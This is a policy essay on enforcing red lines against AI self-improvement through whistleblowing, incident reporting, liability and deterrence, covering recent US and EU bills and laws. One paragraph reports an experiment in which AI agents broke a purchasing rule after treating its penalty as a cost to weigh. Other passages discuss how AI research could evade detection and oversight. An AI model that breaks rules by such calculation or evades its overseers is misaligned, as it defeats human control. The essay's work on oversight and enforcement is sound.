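# Enforcing AI red lines without technical verification: whistleblowing, incident reporting, liability and scientific norms

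## What are the red lines on AI self-improvement, and why are they hard to verify?

In AI policy, a red line is a limit on the development or behaviour of AI systems that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Most safety rules instead let a developer go ahead once it has reduced the risk enough. Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines on subjects including help with weapons of mass destruction and AI control over nuclear launch. The red line on self-improvement would forbid, or at least restrict, AI systems that make themselves more capable or build their own successors. It is unusually hard to enforce because the activity it covers looks much like the everyday work of an AI company's research staff.

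The full form of that activity is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human input. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who predicted in 1964 that building the first machine smarter than humans would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The report draws on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants were concerned that as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people understand how the resulting models came about, so fewer can spot faults in them. They were also concerned that if progress speeds up, companies and governments will have less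 time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are, but broadly agreed that they are possible and worth preparing for.

No company has announced full RSI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Companies do have automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test AI models. The term covers everything from a coding assistant to a laboratory that runs without people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. *Policy can still work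 on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that some people now expect full RSI as early as the summer of 2027. One camp at the 2025 workshop expected progress to level off long before that.

### From the Beijing statement to the bills of late 2026

The proposed line began as a flat prohibition. In March 2024, participants at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The wording limits what a system is able to do, so a model with the capacity to improve itself would be over the line even if nobody ever used it that way. It also requires a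 human to both approve the work and take part in it.

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They left the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers' examples included self-replication without human authorisation. Researchers have since drafted treaties, some with clauses to protect whistleblowers, but the proposals closest to becoming law are domestic ones in the United States.

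By then the demand had shifted from prohibition towards slowing development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the office of Congressman Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a given level of capability appear within a jurisdiction. Strictly speaking, pacing is not a red line, because it permits the activity as long as it goes slowly enough. The proposals of late 2026 mix red lines and pacing, sometimes within a single clause.

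On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The agency recommended giving the state authority to cap the development and use of RSI, along with emergency shutdown powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office, describes RSI as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A cap implies that some RSI is acceptable, so someone must decide how to measure it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect.

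The most detailed attempt in Congress to limit AI self-improvement is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. A clause quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also require them to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. That seems right, but the draft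 would authorise CAISI to set a red line rather than set one itself, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, also outlined on 19 November, is the least prescriptive of the three leading federal bills. It adds a category of catastrophic risk for RSI but contains no binding federal safety standards, so it appears to treat RSI as a risk to assess rather than a prohibited activity.

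The strictest and most lenient proposals come from other members of Congress. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which the government would only track the capability.

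None of these binds anyone today. The Beijing statement and the Global Call are appeals. California has recommendations but no statute, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose sponsors were still inviting comment in November, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill Congress has not passed. The only limit anyone has adopted is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation, and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei's own recommendation was 60 to 90 days. The gap gives some idea of how much a company will restrict itself while its competitors do not, even when its chief executive favours the rule.

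### What technical verification would inspect

Technical verification means checking compliance by measurement or inspection. For AI, the natural place to start is hardware. An inspector can count advanced chips, locate them and monitor how heavily their owners use them. Data centres large enough to train a frontier model use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A company's training records show how much computation and what data each run used, and an inspector could rerun part of a training job to see whether the results match the records. The most intrusive methods give outsiders access to the code and the people writing it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

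Such methods suit a rule about very large training runs, because those runs need thousands of chips for weeks or months, but they are much less suited to a rule about self-improvement.

AI self-improvement is hard to verify partly because the gain may lie in software. If an AI system finds a better training algorithm, the company gets a more capable model from the same chips and the same amount of electricity, so a count of the hardware would not reveal the change. The improvement might be a few hundred lines of code, which a person could take out of the building or a second group could discover independently.

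Automated AI research also looks like ordinary research. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the tasks of scientists, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting results, and the tasks of engineers, such as writing code, watching experiments for crashes and building datasets. An AI system that takes over any of these tasks submits the same kinds of job to the same computers as a person would. Some of this automation is already routine. Companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade the answers of other models, which once needed human judgement. A ban on AI contributing to the training of AI, if applied literally, would therefore stop most of the industry immediately.

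There is also no obvious point at which AI assistance becomes automation. Toner and colleagues chose not to separate the two cleanly, because real research mixes human and machine contributions in complicated ways. A company might hand over coding to AI this year, experiment design next year and the choice of research direction the year after, with each step looking like a modest extension of the last.

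Better data would help, but perhaps less than hoped. At the time of the workshop, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish about their use of AI in research, and the first transparency laws for frontier developers did not focus on that use. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could happen with few outward signs. Even good indicators might not settle the argument, because experts with different theories of how AI research works would interpret the same numbers differently. For example, an expert who expects progress to meet a bottleneck soon might not be alarmed by a doubling in research speed.

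Inspection can still help. Software ideas need testing, and if the important tests need a lot of computing power, whoever controls the chips can control the pace of progress. This is the reasoning behind proposals to limit the percentage of a company's computing power that goes to research and development, which Hashim and colleagues mention as one form that state legislation might take. An inspector can check compliance with such a limit without first deciding what counts as self-improvement. However, the limit restrains human researchers as much as automated ones, and it doesn't prevent any gains an AI system can find within the allowance. The size of those gains is disputed, and is probably the largest uncertainty about how far technical verification could go.

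### A borderline case

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, works overnight at a frontier AI company. It proposes 400 small changes to the training recipe for the next model. In the morning an engineer reads the agent's summary, spends twenty minutes on the list and approves all of it. The agent then tests the changes and writes the dozen that help into the recipe.

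This case probably doesn't cross the line in California's description of RSI, because the system did have human input, though only three seconds of it per experiment. Under the Beijing wording, the engineer certainly gave explicit approval, but it is a stretch to call this assistance. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, whether a line was crossed would depend on what CAISI had specified as meaningful oversight. It might also depend on how much more capable the next model turned out to be, which nobody would know until the company had trained it.

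Something close to this already happens. An employee of a frontier company told the 2025 workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for future models, far more than the employee could have made by hand. AI is thus producing the material that makes the next AI better, and producing more of it than one person is likely to check carefully, though few people would call this recursive self-improvement.

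In the imagined case, an inspector with full access to the records would find 400 approvals, each with a name and a time. A regulator could also require a minimum time per review or written reasons for each decision, but an agent can draft those reasons too. Compliance depends on whether the engineer understood the changes and could have refused them, and the engineer and a few colleagues are the people most likely to know that.

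Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this problem, because a date is easier to check than a degree of understanding. But somebody still has to define what counts as using a model to build its successors. If the new model fixes a bug in the software that schedules training jobs, it has helped a little, and a company under pressure will find many similar small uses for it during the 14 days.

### Three kinds of actor and four means of enforcement

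How hard it is to verify a red line also depends on who is doing the work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are few and rich, and their employees can see what is going on. Laws define these developers by the computing power they use in training and often by revenue as well. Academic researchers usually have far less computing power, but they publish methods that anyone can copy, and they depend on universities, funders and journals. Hobbyists are the hardest to observe. Many work with open weights, which are model parameters (numbers learned in training) that anyone can download, run and modify. Someone with open weights and a rented machine can set an agent to work on improving its own model, and there may be no employer or colleague who would find out.

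When measurement can't show whether a red line was crossed, enforcement has to rely on people who know what happened and on their reasons for speaking or staying silent. The law can encourage insiders to come forward by making their report a protected disclosure, which means their employer may not punish them for it. It can also require companies to tell a government office about critical safety incidents, the term several US laws and bills use for events that a frontier developer must report. That duty could in principle extend to self-improvement incidents, in which an AI system helps improve itself or a successor beyond what anyone authorised or beyond a set limit. Courts and regulators can impose liability for harm, or penalties for the breach itself. Researchers also enforce norms about acceptable work on one another through reputation, publication and funding. In the borderline case,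 a colleague could report the twenty-minute review, or the company could have to disclose it. If harm followed, a court might treat the review as careless.

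## When does the threat of a penalty deter?

Whistleblowing and incident reporting make it more likely that someone finds out about a violation. Liability, fines and the disapproval of colleagues determine what the violator loses. Deterrence depends on how the likely loss compares with what the violator hopes to gain.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of this choice in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. The expected utility of an offence is:

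EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, including "psychic" income such as excitement or prestige. The probability of conviction is p, and f is the punishment converted into money. The function U gives the value the person places on each outcome. For someone who is risk-neutral, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is exactly as bad as losing $100 for certain, and the formula reduces to Y − pf. If g is the gain, meaning Y minus what the person could have made by obeying the law, then a penalty deters when:

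p × f > g

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. For an AI company, g includes any market share it would lose to a rival by complying. The probability p is the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of detection. The penalty f includes lost jobs and reputations as well as fines.

Inspectors and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker noted that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can therefore save money without weakening deterrence by catching fewer offenders and punishing those it catches more heavily. Fines can only rise so far, because violators can't pay more than they have. People also don't seem to respond equally to the probability of punishment and its severity.

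Even a very low chance of punishment can deter if compliance is cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative case from Indian data protection, in which complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year and a punished breach costs it 3.5 billion in penalties and lost reputation. A 3% chance of being caught and punished for a breach is then enough to deter the company. A frontier developer that obeys a red line on self-improvement might lose its place in the market, so a 3% chance would probably not deter it.

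### Certainty, severity and speed

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on crime in 2013. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summarized his review for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the chance of getting caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Nagin later narrowed the claim in *Deterrence*, writing that the good evidence concerns the chance of apprehension and that there is little evidence on whether making conviction or prison more likely after an arrest deters crime.

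Longer sentences have had small effects at best. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one strike. Nagin also cites longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, which had no apparent effect, and a Florida study that found no clear drop in offending at 18, when adult penalties begin. By contrast, when police in one randomised experiment roughly doubled patrols at high-crime locations, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. In separate work on US cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that 10% more police reduces crime, weighted by its cost to society,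 by about 5%.

Much of this effect probably comes from police being visible, so it may not carry over to AI research. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Unauthorised AI research is more like fraud, since people do it at their desks with accounts they are allowed to use.

Researchers know least about how the speed of a penalty affects deterrence. Nagin points out that even the theory is ambiguous, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but some people would rather get a prison term over with. For AI, speed also matters because a penalty may arrive after the violator has secured an advantage from the violation.

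Studies of regulated companies are closer to the AI case and suggest that modest penalties can deter violations. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators recorded 423 violations of water pollution limits and issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Yet one additional fine reduced violations throughout the state where it was imposed by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

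However, the mills had to report their own discharges every month, and employees who falsified a report risked jail. The regulator already knew about most violations, so a fine mainly showed other mills that the regulator was willing to act. A fine for crossing an AI red line would show other companies the same thing, but it would do less to deter a company that expected nobody to find out.

Publicity can also deter. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about violations in 2009, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one release improved compliance at other sites as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers seem to have feared their workers' reactions. This is encouraging for enforcing AI red lines, because skilled AI staff can easily find other jobs. Still, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) concluded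 that deterrence cannot explain all compliance.

Some people obey a rule because it is a rule, and attaching a penalty to it can weaken that motive. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports the same effect in AI agents. In the experiment, agents running on 12 models received an environmental purchasing rule and a list of vendors, and the compliant vendors cost nearly twice as much as the others. Stating the penalty could lead agents to treat the rule as a calculation instead of an obligation, and the calculation favoured breaking it. This matters for automated research, where an agent may decide whether to stay within a limit.

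### How weak channels of detection combine

No single channel is likely to detect most violations of a red line on self-improvement, but several weak ones can add up. If channel i detects a violation with probability pᵢ, and the channels are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose insiders, incident reports, auditors, journalists and rival companies each have an independent 20% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of detection is about 67%.

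Real channels are not independent, because whatever defeats one often defeats others. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on some AI research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Many of the mechanisms, such as reviewing training code or monitoring what models are asked to do, only work on chips that inspectors know about, so a violator with a hidden data centre escapes all of them.

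For example, suppose half of all violators have a hidden site where none of the five channels works, and each channel has a 40% chance of catching any other violator. Each channel still catches 20% of violators on average, but the combined chance of detection is 46%, compared with 67% if the channels were independent. Adding more channels that also miss the hidden sites could never raise it above 50%.

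Ambiguity can keep a violation from being detected, just as a hidden site can. If nobody saw anything wrong with the engineer's twenty-minute review of 400 changes, no colleague would report it, the company would not file an incident report, and the records would satisfy an auditor.

Channels can also help each other, for example when an insider tells inspectors where to look. A new channel is most useful if it works where the existing ones fail. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and neither requires knowing in advance where the chips are.

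Detection is also only the first step toward punishment. Nagin notes that the probability of punishment is the chance of apprehension multiplied by the chance of prosecution after apprehension, and so on through the later stages. If a regulator has a 67% chance of detecting a violation, a 50% chance of then bringing a case and a 50% chance of winning it, the violator faces a 17% chance of punishment.

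### A company, a university group and a hobbyist

The figures below are illustrative. I have invented all of them to show how the inequality can fail, and none is an estimate.

| | Frontier company | University group | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from crossing the line | $20 billion | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Chance of punishment after detection | 60% | 5% | 50% |
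| Penalty, including lost reputation | $2 billion | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Expected penalty | $600 million | $80,000 | $500 |
| Term that fails | Size of the penalty | Chance of punishment after detection | Chance of detection |

The company's 50% chance of detection combines three channels, treated as independent: insiders (30%), government evaluators (20%) and incident reports (10%). The main problem is the size of the penalty. Even if punishment were certain, the company would pay $2 billion for something worth $20 billion. At the same probabilities, the penalty would have to be about $67 billion to deter it. The lesson that certainty matters more than severity probably comes from crimes whose punishment already far outweighs the gain, so it doesn't apply here.

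The gain is also the least certain number in the table. If crossing the line were worth only $500 million, the same penalty would deter. And a company acts through employees, who may gain little from a violation and could lose their careers or go to prison. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

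The university group is easy to detect because it publishes its methods, but it escapes punishment because its university, funders and journals rarely treat the work as a violation. It is the closest of the three to being deterred. A 19% chance of punishment after detection would be enough to deter it, without any new means of detection.

The hobbyist leaves hardly anything to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Eight H100s are more than most consumers own, but too few for any known method to find reliably. Larger tests are easier to detect. Raising the hobbyist's fine to $1 million would satisfy the inequality in theory, but few hobbyists could pay it.

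### Violators who expect no punishment

One objection to relying on penalties is that nobody can punish a violator after an irreversible catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning that they could not pay for the harm. Penalties may also fail to deter a developer who expects to win the race and believes that the winner will be too powerful or too useful to punish.

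When people have too little to lose for the threat of a penalty after harm to deter them, the usual response is to punish the act before any harm occurs. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act that earns someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. For the threat to deter, the person must have at least 500 to lose if the law punishes only harm, but only 50 if it always punishes the act. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers another response, that precautions against smaller, insurable catastrophes should also reduce the existential risks correlated with them.

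Someone who expects a catastrophe also has a reason to hold back, even without a penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to break an AI agreement and finds that a high enough chance of catastrophe removes the temptation entirely. The paper calls this unrealistic, because a state confident of winning could give up some of its lead to make its project safer.

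Punishing the act is less likely to deter someone who expects to win, because the prize may exceed any penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. In arbitrary units, each gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts the race. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. If a successful advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the same formula would require an 83% chance. Deterrence by penalty therefore depends heavily on how much winning is worth and whether it puts the winner beyond the reach of a penalty.

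The threat of liability also does little to deter people who sincerely believe their work is safe, because they expect no harm and so no punishment for it. Shavell gives the example of an insecticide that the state knows is carcinogenic but the user does not. In that case, the state has to ban the product or tell people about the danger.

A penalty for crossing the line, whether or not harm follows, answers part of this objection. A developer who is sure that a self-improving system is safe can still expect a fine for building one. But the penalty deters only developers who recognise that their work crosses the line, and the engineer with the 400 changes might not. Shavell's analysis favours punishing acts when the state understands the danger better than the people it regulates, and punishing harm when they understand it better. AI companies often know more about their systems than regulators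 do, which is a reason to punish harm instead, but a red line is meant to avoid waiting for harm.

### Deterrence and early warning

Detection can be useful even when it deters nobody, because early warning gives other people time to respond after a violation has begun. Early warning can require much more monitoring than deterrence does. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that 68% to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring.

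A warning is only useful if there is still time to act on it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause but only 8.6 if it starts a year in. Discovering the later violation ten months after it began would be too late to prevent the overtaking, though it could still support a punishment.

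This changes how valuable it is to detect each actor in the table. A 50% chance of catching the frontier company could be very valuable even though the fine is inadequate, if a government had the power to halt the project. The university group's paper would alert others to a new method, but it would also teach them how to use it. A 2% chance of detecting the hobbyist would provide little warning and little deterrence.

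Early warning is especially useful against people who think their work is safe, since they have less reason to hide it. Heavy penalties can undermine early warning by giving these people a reason to hide their work. A regulator that wants to hear about mistakes early may have to give lighter penalties to people who report themselves than to people who conceal what happened.

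## What protects AI workers who report a violation?

Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, so a worker fired for warning the government about a dangerous project has no legal claim unless a statute provides one. Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, but they do not guarantee that anyone acts on the report, and the worker usually has to sue after losing the job.

### How a whistleblower statute works

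Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells the state attorney general that an AI agent is changing how the next model is trained, with almost no human review. A month later the company fires the researcher, citing poor performance.

Legal protection for an AI worker who reports a violation depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. Many whistleblower statutes protect only employees, which leaves out contractors, and some protect only employees in certain jobs. Nearly every statute protects reports of illegal acts, but fewer protect reports of dangers that break no law. A worker who turns out to be wrong is usually still protected if their belief was reasonable. A statute may protect a report to a regulator or a manager but not a post on social media.

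The outcome of a dispute over why a worker was fired can depend on who has the burden of proof. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, she denies the reason it gave, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under some statutes, the worker only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

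If the researcher wins, how much they benefit depends on the remedy. A court might order the company to reinstate them, pay lost wages or pay a fine.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Safety staff for catastrophic dangers; all employees for breaches of law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
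| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of law | Substantial and specific danger to the public; breaches of law | Substantial and specific danger to the public; breaches of law | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Public bodies, usually after a supervisor | Government agencies, supervisors, board members | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
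| Burden of proof | Shifts to the employer | Mostly on the worker | AI act does not copy California's shift | Shifts to the employer | Shifts to the employer |
| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 | Job back, lost pay, fine of up to $10,000, punitive damages | Job back, lost pay, up to $10,000 in damages, $10,000 penalty | Full compensation; national penalties | Job back, double back pay, damages |
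| In force | AI rules since January 2026 | Yes | General law yes; AI act from January 2027 | For the AI Act, since August 2026 | No |

### California's covered employees

According to the text on FindLaw, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

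The worker only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it had independent reasons for the punishment. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting.

Critics object mainly to SB 53's definition of a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Early drafts of the bill were similarly broad, but legislators narrowed it between 2 and 5 September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The outlet estimated that the final wording excludes thousands of junior and mid-level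 staff, as well as freelancers and board members.

Supporters of SB 53 have defended the compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, stressed that it protects some safety reports even when nobody has broken a law. He called this a bold new step, though federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports and covered more workers.

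The definition might be broader than critics fear. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone responsible for information security might be covered. On a narrow reading, only part of the safety team would be. Either way, the definition is poorly suited to self-improvement. The engineers and researchers working on a training run are the most likely to know that an AI agent has taken over its design, but their jobs may not include managing safety incidents.

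California's general whistleblower statute does protect those engineers, because it covers every employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law by their employer. LawAI concludes that this includes breaches of SB 53. The criticism is therefore right about reports of dangers, but too strong if it suggests that most employees have no protection at all. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, contrary to the San Francisco Public Press's claim that it protects most warnings only after harm has occurred. Contractors, who often do safety testing, generally have no protection under either statute.

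Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter. LawAI found that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause", which is harder to show, to be protected from retaliation. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person. Someone who used the channel properly could therefore lose their anonymity, then their job, and have no claim under SB 53.

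The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue. A lawsuit could cost the developer more, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what a worker can recover.

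### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that the bill no longer had one when the legislature passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also dates the removal to an amendment before those signed in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendments.

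AI workers in New York rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects them better than SB 53 in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring a minimum number of deaths. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. However, workers normally have to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before going to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. The second exception could matter in AI research, where a company could delete a training log in seconds. Workers also face a heavier burden of proof than in California, and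 may have to pay the employer's legal fees if a court finds the claim baseless.

Illinois has combined the two approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53, including the narrow definition of a covered employee. But the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger. The new law adds protection for disclosing "any violation" of its terms and does not specify a recipient. That wording might protect an employee who went to a journalist, though a court could read it more narrowly.

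The fines in the Illinois AI act, which reach $3 million for repeat violations, cover failures such as not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. A worker who faced retaliation would have to use the state's general law, which provides for back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a $10,000 penalty payable to the worker.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a much wider group, including contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. LawAI notes that leaving relatives unprotected could discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Under the directive, if a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions.

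Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Workers can go straight to the authorities, including the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, before the protection against retaliation began. Workers may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. A worker worried about automated research would therefore have to argue, for example, that the company had failed in its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks.

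### Dangerous but legal work

The main gap in whistleblower protection is that most AI self-improvement is legal. A law that protects only reports of illegal acts would not protect an employee who reported fully automated research, however dangerous the work was.

Laws that also cover dangers offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose a colleague reports the engineer who spent twenty minutes approving an agent's 400 changes to a training recipe. New York would protect the colleague only if they reasonably believed that the approval posed a substantial and specific danger to the public. Any danger would come from a model that the company hasn't finished training, and the colleague may be unable to say what it would do or whom it would harm. In California, the colleague would also need to be a covered employee and to connect the review to an incident harming more than 50 people. LawAI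 worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from reporting.

SB 53 offers a partial way around this. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and must not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promised careful human review of every change an agent made to a training recipe, the twenty-minute review might breach it, and any employee could report the breach. Violations of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would probably become reportable in the same way if the company put the waiting period in its framework. However, a company can change its framework to remove an inconvenient promise, provided it publishes a justification.

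A red line would be harder to evade if it were written into law. If California enacted a cap on recursive self-improvement, every employee in the state could report a suspected breach as a violation of law, without having to be on the safety team or estimate how many deaths the breach could cause. A federal limit would have a similar effect in all three states, because their general whistleblower laws also protect reports of federal violations. These laws apply to universities and small companies too, but they might not protect a student who is not an employee, and a hobbyist working alone has no employees who could report a violation.

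A red line would also give the officials who receive a report a rule to enforce. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. At present, an employee could take a serious risk to report something the government cannot stop.

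If a red line were vaguely worded, the engineer's colleague would still be unsure whether there was anything to report, but would not lose protection for a reasonable mistake.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The gap became a public issue in 2024, and so did the contracts that AI companies used to keep people quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned). William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that signers also had to keep the agreement itself secret.

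After the press reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel their vested equity. This was a change of company policy, and Kokotajlo had little legal protection when he refused to sign.

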